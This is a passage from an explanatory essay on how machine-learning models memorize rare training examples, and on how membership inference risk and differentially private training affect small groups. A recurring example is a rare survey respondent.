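In the Gaussian problem, the minimum excess is proportional to d/n, where n is the number of holders in the data. An algorithm can get close to this minimum by averaging the records and keeping the average for only about d/n of the measurements. Averaging cancels much of the individual variation and leaves the common pattern, so fewer measurements are enough. Feldman and colleagues proved that this works for n up to roughly √d, or about 100 here. In that range, collecting more records is essentially the only way to reduce memorization without losing accuracy.

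They also analysed a yes/no version of the same problem. The view is a hidden pattern of 10,000 answers, and each holder agrees with about 61% of them, slightly more than chance. The required memorization again falls in proportion to d/n at first, but it drops to almost nothing once n exceeds roughly √d log d, about 900 here. With 1,000 holders, taking the majority answer at each position recovers the entire pattern with less than a one-in-a-million chance of any mistake, so the model can contain the pattern and virtually nothing about any individual.

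The requirement falls much faster in Brown and colleagues' problem, where the view fixes a few details completely. With two records, about half of the irrelevant details already disagree, so the algorithm can discard them. With ten, only about 519 details still agree in every record, and 500 of those are the fixed ones. Each new record halves the coincidental matches and so roughly doubles the share of useful details among those that are left. The number of details the model has to store falls with the square of that share, which gives a bound of about d/2^(2n), a fourfold drop with each extra holder. (The proof subtracts a smaller term, which at this d is already around 1,300 bits, so the theorem itself forces little memorization beyond the first holder or two.)

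The table gives the approximate excess, in bits, that an accurate model needs when d is 10,000. It leaves out constants and logarithms, which matter. With the constants kept, the Gaussian figure for one holder was about 2,500.

| How the view shows | 1 holder | 10 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern in many measurements (Gaussian) | 10,000 | 1,000 | at least 10 |
| Faint pattern in many yes/no details | 10,000 | 1,000 | almost none |
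| A few details completely fixed (sparse Boolean) | 10,000 | almost none | almost none |

Real perspectives probably include all of these. A denomination with strict rules on a few procedures resembles the sparse problem, and a handful of members might be enough to distinguish doctrine from coincidence. A general distrust of hospitals that slightly shifts a person's answers to hundreds of questions is more like the faint patterns. More people would have to share that distrust before its holders stopped being exposed, even though none of their individual answers was unusual.

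The figures also depend heavily on d. If the developer trains only on forty yes/no answers, a model can memorize at most 40 bits, because that is the most the whole record can contain. Representing Ruth's comment as thousands of numbers, as language models do internally, brings the example closer to the theorem's setting.

### What ten holders mean for each of them

Feldman and colleagues give only totals for a view, but an average per person follows from their result. If records are independent draws from the same distribution, the amounts of information a model holds about each one separately add up to no more than the amount it holds about all of them together. Brown and colleagues use a similar step in one of their proofs. In the Gaussian problem, an algorithm that meets the bound for ten holders therefore holds at most roughly 100 bits about each on average, a hundredth of the 10,000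 it holds about Ruth when she is alone.

A hundred bits can still be enough to identify someone, because the right 26 bits can single out one person in a country of 50 million. The hundred bits is also an average, so the amount could vary widely among the ten. And it applies only to algorithms designed to store as little as possible. The theorem sets a minimum, and ordinary training could leave far more in the model.

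Recruiting nine more people who hold Ruth's view would therefore protect her, but it would expose the nine to some extent, since the model previously stored nothing about them. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on whether they agreed to it. Storing 100 bits about each of ten people seems better than storing 10,000 about one, particularly if 10,000 bits would be enough to reconstruct Ruth's comment.

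The calculation assumes that all ten people share one pattern. Suppose five of them are nurses whose answers differ so much from the others' that the algorithm has to learn two patterns. Each pattern then has five holders and requires about 2,000 bits, so the total is 4,000 bits instead of 1,000, and the average per person is 400 instead of 100. In this problem, the total grows with the square of the number of patterns. If all ten people disagreed with one another, the model would need 100,000 bits, and being part of a group of ten would not protect any of them from memorization.

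People who share a view can also be too similar. If all ten belong to one parish, averaging won't remove the priest's favourite phrases or the name of the local hospital, because those appear in every record. The algorithm may then treat these details as part of the view. It would have a better chance of separating them from the view if the ten members came from ten parishes.

Memorization can also persist across the dataset as a whole when more people share each view. Suppose 10,000 equally common views are spread over about 92,000 respondents, roughly nine for each. Hardly any view has only one holder, so the results about singletons imply that very little memorization is required. But if each view is a Gaussian cluster, a model that predicts most of them well still needs about 1,100 bits per view, or 11 million in total. Feldman and colleagues proved a general version of this result, in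 which each group's contribution to the total depends on how many examples it has.

All of this assumes that learning one view doesn't help a model learn another. Brown and colleagues call this assumption a significant simplification for language and images, though they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it. They think the essential conditions are that records mix useful and irrelevant information and that the algorithm can't separate the two. If 1,000 respondents from a related denomination use the same reasoning about ventilators, a model could learn from them which of Ruth's details matter and memorize fewer of the rest.

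### What an attacker can detect

The per-person average also covers only what the model reveals on its own, without other data an attacker might have. If the model stores the exact average of ten records, an attacker who already has nine of them can multiply the average by ten and subtract those nine to recover the tenth in full.

Attackers usually know less than that. In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) measured how well attackers do without access to the other records. They took image classifiers pretrained on a large general dataset, trained them further on smaller datasets with varying numbers of examples per class, and ran membership inference attacks on them. They recorded the attacker's advantage, which is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms.

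The advantage fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples per class. A simplified model of training may explain why. If a model stores the average of S examples, one example moves that average by an amount proportional to 1/S, while chance variation among the others moves it by about 1/√S. The effect of one example relative to that variation therefore shrinks as 1/√S. Going from ten examples per class to 1,000 cuts the advantage about tenfold.

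The most exposed examples benefited much less. On one medical dataset, the same hundredfold increase would cut an attacker's advantage against the most exposed example only about 3.5-fold. Tobaben and colleagues also estimated how many examples per class a two-class problem needs before attacks do no better than differential privacy with an epsilon of 1 would allow. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the estimate was 160 for the average example and about 7 million for the most exposed one. The second figure is a long extrapolation, but no rare view will have close to 7 million holders in a dataset.

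These results concern classes of images rather than perspectives, and the classifiers had little left to learn from the sensitive data. Networks trained from scratch seem to be more vulnerable. Still, the results suggest that even when enough people share a view to hide a typical member of the group, an unusual member may get little protection. Ruth, who makes a personal exception for feeding tubes, could be easy to detect even among 1,000 people who agree with her about ventilators.

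### How much differential privacy lets a group contribute

Differential privacy protects against the attacker with nine of the ten records, because the guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. It also limits what a model can learn from a group. Vadhan (2017) proves in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* that, ignoring delta, changing k people's data can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^(kε). The proof changes one person's data at a time.

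Suppose training without any holders has a 0.5% chance of producing a model that predicts the denomination's answers well. With an epsilon of 0.1 for each person, the limits are:

| Holders in the data | Largest factor | Highest possible chance of learning the view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.55% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.4% |
| 50 | 148 | 74% |

Vadhan presents this as protection for small groups, but it is an obstacle for a group that wants the model to learn its view. Vadhan also notes that the definition stops being useful when epsilon is below 1/n, where n is the size of the whole dataset. Even everyone's data together can then change a probability by a factor of less than about 2.7, so the result barely depends on the data. If fewer than 1/epsilon people in a larger dataset hold a view, their combined data has similarly little effect on the result. At an epsilon of 0.1, that is fewer than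 ten people.

Delta loosens the limit by adding as much as k·e^(kε)·δ to the probability for a group of k people. With a delta of 0.00001 and an epsilon of 0.1, this adds up to about 7 percentage points for 50 people who share a view. With 73 or more people, the added term exceeds 1, so the rule no longer limits what the group can contribute.

These are upper bounds, and a private algorithm can fall far below them. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs the same model satisfies differential privacy at every epsilon, but it never learns a view, however many people hold it.

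Publishing a list of the denominations in the survey is a simpler task than training, but it shows how large the gap can be. *Plume* (2022), which describes a system for computing private statistics, explains that such a list can't include every entry, because a sufficiently rare one could reveal that a specific person is in the data. A standard remedy is to count the people behind each entry, add random noise, and publish the entries whose noisy count passes a threshold. With epsilon at 0.1, delta at 0.00001, and one denomination per person, the threshold has to be about 109, so a denomination needs about that many respondents for an even chance of appearing.

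There is a better method than the noisy threshold. According to *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026), earlier researchers found an optimal algorithm for the case where each person contributes one entry. It publishes every entry with the highest probability that the guarantee permits. Applying the differential privacy inequality one respondent at a time shows that this algorithm has an even chance of publishing an entry shared by 86 respondents, while the noisy threshold needs 109. With fifty respondents, the probability is about 1.4% for the optimal algorithm and about 0.13% for the noisy threshold.

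Fifty holders do much worse here than in the table because a denomination that nobody mentions has no chance of appearing on the list. Multiplying zero by 148 still gives zero, so only delta allows the denomination to appear. The same would apply to a model that could learn a view only from its holders. A model already trained on the clergy's pamphlet would start with a better chance of producing the view, and fifty holders could then raise that chance a good deal. Whether they would depends on the training method, and DP-SGD, the standard private training method for neural networks, doesn't guarantee reaching the ceiling.

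## Do real models memorize rare examples, and whose data is most exposed?

Feldman's theorem doesn't show that ordinary neural networks memorize singletons, or that what they memorize helps them with other examples. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested both on labelled images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, and other researchers have since run similar tests on text.

### Removing memorized images

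Feldman and Zhang trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data, because measuring label memorization separately for each of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Each image was missing from about 30% of the training sets, so they could use the same networks to compare results with and without each image. With 2,000 networks, the typical error of a memorization score is at most about 0.05 by their formula.

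The experiments used three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories). The networks memorized little of MNIST, where each digit has thousands of similar examples. In ImageNet, about 32% of the images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing these images and retraining lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, only slightly more than the roughly 2.6 points lost by removing the same number of random images.

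More specifically, the theory also predicts that memorizing an image should help a model classify particular new images from the same subpopulation. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images in the same category where the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
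|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of all test images | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

For CIFAR-100, they then removed the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and retrained. Accuracy on the 888 matched test images fell from 72% to 45%, while accuracy on the other test images barely changed. This closely matches what the theorem describes.

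When one image raised accuracy on another by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. In a survey, that would be like Ruth filling in the form twice, which wouldn't show that her answers help with anyone else. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects from different sets.

Most memorized images had no detectable benefit. The networks memorized 18,099 CIFAR-100 images at the 0.25 level, and fewer than 6% of those appear in a matched pair. The test set may be too small to reveal the benefit of the others. In Feldman's Zipf example, where a typical singleton's subpopulation has a frequency of about 0.47 in 50,000, at most 9% of singletons would have a match among 10,000 new examples, the size of the CIFAR-100 test set. But we would also expect this result if networks memorize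 far more than they need to.

Feldman and Zhang also tested where in the network memorization happens. They trained a network once on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. By this measure, only 38 images counted as memorized, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. They concluded that most memorization happens in the earlier layers, which build the network's internal representation of an image. A developer therefore couldn't remove Ruth's influence from such a network by retraining only the last layer.

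### The same test on text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three language tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. They computed the memorization scores with an influence function, which estimates how a trained model's prediction for an example would change if that example counted slightly less in training, so they didn't need to retrain thousands of models. In all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. Removing the most memorized 30% of the film-review sentences lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%.

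The film-review dataset also labels individual phrases as positive or negative, so Zheng and Jiang could check whether memorized sentences were unusual. Positive phrases made up about 23% of the phrases in negative sentences on average, but 36% in the most memorized tenth and 15% in the least memorized tenth. The words that contributed most to memorization tended to suggest the wrong label, such as praise for a film's "tremendous promise" in a sentence that goes on to pan it. If opinions work similarly, a model may have to memorize people with unusual combinations of commitments more than people with extreme views. Ruth would be one such person if she gave most of the majority's reasons but reached the opposite conclusion about ventilators.

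These experiments were small, with at most 10,000 training examples per task. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) tested 18 language models with up to 13 billion parameters in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. They worked mainly with artificial languages whose grammar they had written, which let them separate learning the grammar from memorizing particular strings. The models had always memorized some training strings by the time they performed best on new ones.

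Ghosh and colleagues' explanation differs from Feldman's. A model learns some strings faster than others, so when its average performance peaks, it has already started to memorize the ones it learned early. When they temporarily dropped strings that the model had already learned, memorization fell, and performance on new strings stayed about the same or improved. So a model at its best average performance may have memorized more than it needed to.

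### Telling rare cases from errors

Feldman and Zhang found that the most memorized images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. This is expected, because the other training examples are no more help in predicting a wrong label than in predicting the correct label of a rare image.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* argues that current methods go wrong by failing to distinguish between categories with few examples, atypical examples within a category, and noise. A method that stops a model from memorizing noise may also discard the atypical cases that make the model fair to small groups.

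The survey describes a proposed way to tell atypical cases from outliers. Separately trained models should agree about a valid rare example, and their predictions should stay the same under small adversarial changes to the input. This might work for photographs, where a clear picture of an odd-looking bobsled differs visibly from a blur. It is harder to see how it would work for one tick on the ventilator question, because a mistake would have produced the same tick. Ruth's other answers would help more, because if she meant what she ticked, her answers on dialysis and pacemakers should mostly fit the same doctrine, while the answers of someone who ticked boxes at random would not.

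The matched pairs suggest a stronger criterion, which is whether an example improves predictions for a new case. An example that does so can't be just noise. To apply this criterion to Ruth, the developer would need a second person who holds her view and whose answers are kept out of the training data. Asking Ruth to confirm her answer would be easier, but it would show only whether she made a mistake, not whether anyone agrees with her.

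### Combining memorized features

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that memorized rare features can help with new combinations. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* describes networks trained to add the values of three images, each worth 0 to 9. Most of the images were ordinary digits, but ten were unfamiliar handwritten characters that each appeared exactly once in training. The test used pairs of these characters that the network had never seen together.

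Networks that processed each image separately and then combined the results had a low test loss (a measure of error), between 0.14 and 0.18. When the researchers used strong regularization to prevent memorization, the loss rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer had a loss of about 23 with or without this regularization, so composition depended on the network's design as well as on memorization.

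However, the test reused the same ten drawings, so the networks had to recognize memorized drawings in new combinations but never a different drawing of the same character. For the survey, this would show that a model can combine Ruth's stored answer with somebody else's, but not that it can recognize another member of her denomination. The accompanying theorems cover only linear models, and the researchers note that memorization can hurt when a rare feature happens to coincide with something unrelated. If Ruth were also the only respondent from her island, a model might attribute her view to islanders.

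### What language models memorize and reproduce

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the with-and-without comparison to whole documents. They used three collections of about two million documents each, from news sites, the wider web and Wikipedia, and trained 400 small language models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. They then measured how accurately each model predicted the next token (a word or part of a word).

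Tables, lists, multilingual documents and text in capital letters scored highest. News reports of specific events came next, and pages that followed a template scored near zero. Some of the hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them couldn't predict them. The models therefore seem to have memorized unusual form at least as readily as unusual content. If Ruth wrote her comment in capitals, the capitals could raise its score more than her view on ventilators would. Comments in a language that is rare in the data might also be more exposed, even if the opinions in them were ordinary. The absolute scores are probably higher than in normal training, since Zhang and colleagues made 60 passes through the data and the models began to overfit after about five.

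Developers of language models more often publish a reproduction rate. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google DeepMind sampled passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. The Gemma 3 models reproduced training text at a much lower rate than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. Approximate matches, with differences of up to 10%, were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones, so counting only exact matches would miss most of what the models reproduce. In the report on the first models in the series, *Gemma* (2024), approximate matches were only about 50% more common than exact ones.

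An automatic detector found no personal information in the passages that Gemma 3 reproduced. Google DeepMind describes the detector as prone to false alarms, so the result is fairly reassuring about the kinds of information it can detect. But it might miss that a story about a man's last week in a particular hospital identifies his daughter. The published rate is also an average over a very large and varied training set, so it would hardly change if the model could reproduce every word that one survey respondent wrote.

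*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that checking only a model's most likely output also misses a lot of memorized text that repeated sampling would reveal. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) allowed many attempts per passage on emails from the energy company Enron. Pythia 2.8B, an open model, reproduced over 5% of the passages it had trained on, but under 1% of comparable unseen passages.

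Tests for memorization need a comparison with text the model hasn't seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) used "parrot" prompts, which get a model to repeat text. The model matched 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages from outside it, so those matches were not evidence of memorization.

Different measures of memorization can also rank the same texts in opposite orders. When Ghosh and colleagues counted a string as memorized once the model could predict it well enough, the most frequent strings seemed to be memorized first. When they instead compared models trained with and without the string, the rarest strings came first in their main example. But across a whole language, the measures based on this comparison showed about equal memorization for the most frequent tenth of strings and the least frequent tenth.

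Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that documents with more duplicates had lower counterfactual memorization. This may be partly because they could leave out one document while its near-duplicates stayed in the data, whereas Ghosh and colleagues compared against models that had seen no copy of the string. As with Ruth and her sister, a test of whether a model depends on a small group has to leave out the whole group.

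Reproduction rates are closer to the measure that favours frequent strings, so a low rate is weak evidence about whether a model has memorized a comment that appears only once.

### Who bears the risk

In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) measured how much privacy varies among the people or images in a training set. They studied DP-SGD, which limits the size of each example's gradient (the change the example would make to the model's parameters) and then adds noise. The usual epsilon assumes that every example has the largest gradient allowed. They tracked the actual gradients and calculated a separate epsilon for each example.

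On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten categories, individual epsilon values ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, with higher values meaning weaker privacy. Cats, the category with the worst accuracy, had an average epsilon 44.2% higher than automobiles, the category with the best. In a dataset of faces used to predict gender, the racial group with the worst accuracy (labelled Asian) had an average epsilon 35.1% higher than the group with the best (labelled Indian). Groups with worse accuracy generally had weaker privacy too.

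Rarity does not explain the gap between cats and automobiles, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of each. It doesn't fully explain the face results either. The Asian group was the smallest, with about 2,000 images, but the Indian group had only about 2,800 and did better than the Black and White groups, which had about 3,500 and 7,000. An example's epsilon closely tracked its final training loss. An example that the model keeps getting wrong keeps producing large gradients, so it has more effect on the parameters. A rare view will often be hard to fit, but so will a common view that people express in confusing ways.

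A standard way to make a model fairer is to give more weight in training to examples from groups on which its accuracy is poor. Yu and colleagues warn that this would widen the gap in privacy, and suggest collecting more data from the exposed groups instead.

More recent studies have examined data about people, including in models trained without differential privacy. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that minority subgroups were consistently more exposed to membership inference across its datasets. Some methods for making models fairer reduced a subgroup's risk, while others shifted it unevenly.

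*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) measures membership inference attacks on synthetic text generated from medical and other records. It scores the attacks by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Without differential privacy, the best attack on PsyTAR, a set of patients' reviews of psychiatric drugs, reached 0.86 for records with rare labels and 0.80 for records chosen as outliers. In a set of hospital records, it reached 0.77 for patients with at least eight conditions and 0.64 in the outlier audit, so checking only the outliers would have missed the patients most at risk.

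These comparisons can't separate the effect of rarity from other differences between the groups. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*. They took Enron emails containing phone numbers and replaced only the area code with the rarest one in the data. They use "minority" for any under-represented value, including a rare area code. They trained language models on the original or altered emails, then applied methods meant to make the models forget them. In most cases, the altered emails still leaked at least 20% more than the originals, and similar changes to other datasets gave similar results. Since the rest of each email was identical, the rare area code must have caused the difference. If the same holds for survey comments, a request to be forgotten would protect Ruth less than it would protect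 a typical respondent.

Group labels can still be a poor guide to who is exposed. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained sets of 200 classifiers on chest X-rays, each on a random half of the patients. They tested whether patients were easier to detect when their age, sex or race was easy to read from the classifiers' representations. In their main dataset, all 72 associations were statistically equivalent to zero. Erasing the demographic information made diagnosis fairer across age groups but did not reduce leakage. Patients with atypical X-rays tended to be more exposed. Askari and Golnari also summarize an earlier audit by Knolle and colleagues, which found that risk was concentrated in a small share of patients and that group size partly explained why some groups were over-represented among them.

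Patients' exposure depended heavily on the choice of classifier. With the same X-ray representation, the attack's AUC was 0.69 against a simple linear classifier and 0.91 against a larger neural one. The share of patients whom an attacker could detect reliably (an AUC of at least 0.9) rose from 1.4% to about 60%, while average diagnostic performance was practically the same. But the linear classifier could still be worse for patients with rare conditions, the group Feldman's theorem is about, without much effect on the average.

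The same leak can also harm some people more than others. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) recommends separate tests for patients with a diagnosis that appears only once in the data and for patients over 85, because a leaked record from a small group is easier to trace to a person.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) offers some reassurance. An attacker can't use membership alone to establish a person's private attributes with certainty unless the record is unique and the data cover the entire population. Suppose Ruth's denomination has 20,000 members and the survey reached one. An attacker who works out that a woman of her age and region took part can't be sure it was Ruth. She would lose that protection if the denomination had only ten members and all of them responded. Groups like that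 are the ones whose views a developer would find hardest to learn without exposing someone.

### From image classes to human values

The correct label for a photograph of an unusual bobsled doesn't depend on who looks at it, but two members of Ruth's denomination can disagree about ventilators, and Ruth herself may answer differently next year. The film reviews come closer to human values, but the task there was to recognize the verdict in a sentence, and nobody tested whether one reviewer's sentences helped predict another's opinions. The privacy studies used people's records, but they measured who was exposed, not whether the exposure helped a model represent anyone's values.

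A direct test would repeat Feldman and Zhang's experiment with people in place of images. A developer would train a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the respondents, leaving out everyone else's forty answers and comment. The developer would then check whether the models trained on Ruth predicted the answers of another member of her denomination, who was never in the training data, better than the models trained without her. If they did, and no other respondent had the same effect, her data would have the effect that the theorem says a singleton's data can have. If they were better only at predicting Ruth's own answers, they would have memorized her without representing her view.

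This would be practical for multiple-choice answers and small models, but not for a large language model, which would have to be retrained thousands of times. Existing experiments on individual annotators are the nearest substitute. Even the small version would need people recruited specifically for the test, because a random sample of 10,000 new respondents would contain nobody who shares the view of a typical singleton.

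## Does differential privacy reduce accuracy for small groups?

Differential privacy usually reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. The size of this extra loss depends heavily on how a developer trains the model, and some experiments with well-trained models found none. Part of the loss follows from the definition of differential privacy, so no training method can avoid it. The rest comes from the training method, DP-SGD, and developers can sometimes reduce it.

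### How DP-SGD weakens a rare signal

A network learns in many small steps. At each step, DP-SGD does the following:

1. Pick a random batch of examples.
2. For each example, compute the gradient, which is the change to the model's parameters that would most quickly improve its fit to that example.
3. Shorten ("clip") any gradient longer than a fixed bound C to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise, in proportion to C, to every parameter.
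5. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters a little way in the resulting direction.

Ordinary training uses neither clipping nor noise. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all the steps to give the final epsilon.

Suppose a developer trains a model on the survey of 50,000 people in batches of 250, treating each respondent's whole record as one example. If 1,000 respondents hold Ruth's view, a batch contains five of them on average. Early in training, the model fits most people fairly well but fits these respondents badly, so assume that each of their gradients has length 10 and everyone else's has length 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume also that their gradients all point in one direction and that all the others are at right angles to it.

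Without differential privacy, the five holders push the model by 50 in their direction, and the other 245 respondents push it by 490 in theirs. If C is 1, clipping reduces every gradient to length 1, so the holders' push falls to 5 and the others' to 245. The holders' push was about a tenth of the majority's and is now about a fiftieth, because clipping removes nine-tenths of each holder's gradient and half of everyone else's. Suppose the noise then adds a random amount, typically about 0.8, in every direction.

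A push of 5 is easy to distinguish from noise of 0.8. But with fewer holders, most batches contain none of them, and training still adds noise to every batch. The table shows totals for the 200 batches in one pass through the data. Random noise partly cancels out, so noise of 0.8 per batch adds up to about 11 over 200 batches instead of 160.

| Holders in the data | Their push without privacy | Their push after clipping | Typical noise in the same direction |
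|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11 |

More passes over the data help because the holders' combined push grows faster than the noise. After 60 passes, ten holders would have pushed by 600 against noise of about 88, as long as their gradients stayed above the clipping bound. But each pass also raises epsilon. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2019) reports an epsilon of 6.2 after 60 passes over 60,000 images, with nearly the same batch size and noise.

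*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026), a review of these trade-offs, gives a general rule that supports the same conclusion. Private statistics about n people need noise proportional to 1/(εn). A subgroup that makes up a share p of those people has only np members, so the noise relative to the subgroup is proportional to 1/(εnp). At a given ε, surveying more people who don't hold Ruth's view doesn't make the view easier to detect, because np, the number of people who hold it, stays the same. Doubling that number halves the relative noise, as does doubling ε.

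### A cost that no private method can avoid

Feldman proved that any private method loses accuracy on singletons if epsilon is small enough and their labels are hard to guess. This holds even for a very weak guarantee, which protects only each example's label and only in the model's prediction about one case. His Theorem 4.8 limits how often the model can give a singleton its correct label:

$$\Pr[\text{correct}]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,p+\delta$$

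Here p is the probability of the most likely label, judging from all the other examples. An algorithm that hasn't seen the singleton's label can be right at most a share p of the time, and seeing it can multiply that chance by at most e^ε (plus delta). Each singleton that the model gets wrong still adds τ₁ to the expected error, so if the labels in the data are correct,

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{optimum}+\tau_1\times\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{singletons}}\left(1-e^{\varepsilon}p-\delta\right)\Big]$$

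With ten equally likely labels and a negligible delta, a private model can be right about a singleton at most 27% of the time at an epsilon of 1, and 60% at an epsilon of 1.8. Above 2.3, the theorem no longer limits anything. For a yes/no question, that point comes at about 0.7, although applying the guarantee in both directions gives a tighter limit of e^ε/(1+e^ε), or 73% at an epsilon of 1. (These figures are for a guarantee about changing a label. If the guarantee is about adding or removing a record, changing a label takes two steps and uses twice the epsilon.)

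To show how the loss of accuracy can differ between groups, Feldman considers a problem with ten labels in which no example can have a memorization score above 0.5. The frequencies within each group follow a Zipf distribution. The model must get at least 40% of singletons wrong, the same minimum as under label privacy with an epsilon of 1.8.

| Group | Subpopulations | Examples | Lowest possible error | Added error from limited memorization |
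|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Small | 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| Large but more varied | 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If a developer trains one model on the first two groups together, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy for the same privacy. Both groups contain 5,000 subpopulations, but the smaller one has a fifth as many examples, so more of its subpopulations appear only once. About 3.7% of new cases from the large group belong to a subpopulation with exactly one training example, compared with 8.8% in the small group. Getting 40% of those cases wrong lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for the large group and 3.5 points for the small one.

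Most of the small group's disadvantage does not come from differential privacy. Its error is already 9.5 points higher than the large group's without any limit on memorization, and privacy widens the gap by two points. The large group's error increases more in relative terms, nearly doubling while the small group's rises by about a third. Both groups are also far larger than the set of people who hold Ruth's view, who would be a single subpopulation within one of them.

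The third row shows that a group can lose more accuracy even if it isn't small. This happens when its members differ more from one another, because each member's data then gives the model less information about the rest.

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) proved in *How unfair is private learning?* that, on long-tailed data, an algorithm that is private and accurate overall can't also achieve higher accuracy on minority subpopulations. They also showed that a developer who accepts lower overall accuracy can get good fairness even with strict privacy. How much that would help people who share Ruth's view depends on whether the model becomes more accurate for them or only less accurate for everyone else.

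### What happens to small groups in practice

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained classifiers with and without DP-SGD on data in which some groups were much smaller than others. One classifier predicted gender and was trained on 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. DP-SGD reduced its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. Another classifier sorted 60,000 photographs of animals and plants into eight classes. The DP-SGD version, with an epsilon of 4.67, nearly matched the ordinary version on the large classes but did much worse on the small ones. Reptiles were an exception, because both versions recognized them well even though they were fairly rare.

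A third classifier, trained on 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, judged whether tweets were positive or negative. Differential privacy barely affected accuracy on the Standard American English tweets but clearly reduced it on the African-American English ones. Private training was so slow that the researchers simplified the task by adding an emoji to 90% of the tweets, chosen according to each tweet's sentiment and dialect. The models could get most answers right by learning what a few emojis meant, and the emojis for African-American English were rare. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of how privacy affects the learning of rare examples, but weak evidence about how it affects the understanding of a dialect.

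Their most detailed experiment used handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary network recognized 97% of new 8s and 99% of new 2s. A network trained with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 6.2 recognized 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s. Training for longer did not close the gap.

Clipping alone and noise alone each reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93%. Without clipping, the 8s' gradients were large enough to outweigh the noise, and clipped gradients still pointed in a useful direction when no noise was added. Together, clipping and noise reduced accuracy much more, because a batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s, and clipping left their gradients too small to stand out from the noise.

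The fall from 97% to 77% seems to come from DP-SGD and the way the researchers used it, rather than from Theorem 4.8. With ten labels and an epsilon of 6.2, the theorem imposes no limit even on singletons, and there were 500 images of this digit. A better private method might avoid much of the loss. The researchers had also picked the digit that the ordinary network missed most often, so a typical group of 500 might lose less.

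### When the larger group loses more

In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu (2020) repeated the digit experiment with the same imbalance and an epsilon of 6.55. Accuracy on 8s fell from 93% to 25%, far below the 77% in the original experiment. Such a large difference at nearly the same epsilon suggests that accuracy on small groups depends heavily on the details of training.

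They also trained models to predict income from two census datasets, Adult and Dutch, with epsilons of about 3. Men lost more accuracy than women in both datasets, although Adult had twice as many men as women and Dutch had equal numbers.

| Group | People | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with DP-SGD | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% | 7.4 points |
| Adult, women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% | 2.8 points |
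| Dutch, men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% | 15.3 points |
| Dutch, women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 4.7 points |

The group with lower accuracy doesn't always lose more. In the Dutch data, the ordinary model was less accurate for women, but men lost more with differential privacy. In every dataset, the group that lost more had larger gradients under DP-SGD. Small groups often have large gradients, but so do large groups whose members are hard to predict.

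Xu and colleagues analysed a single batch with a slightly different kind of noise. For a group with b people in the batch and gradients of length |g|, the expected error in the group's average gradient is at most

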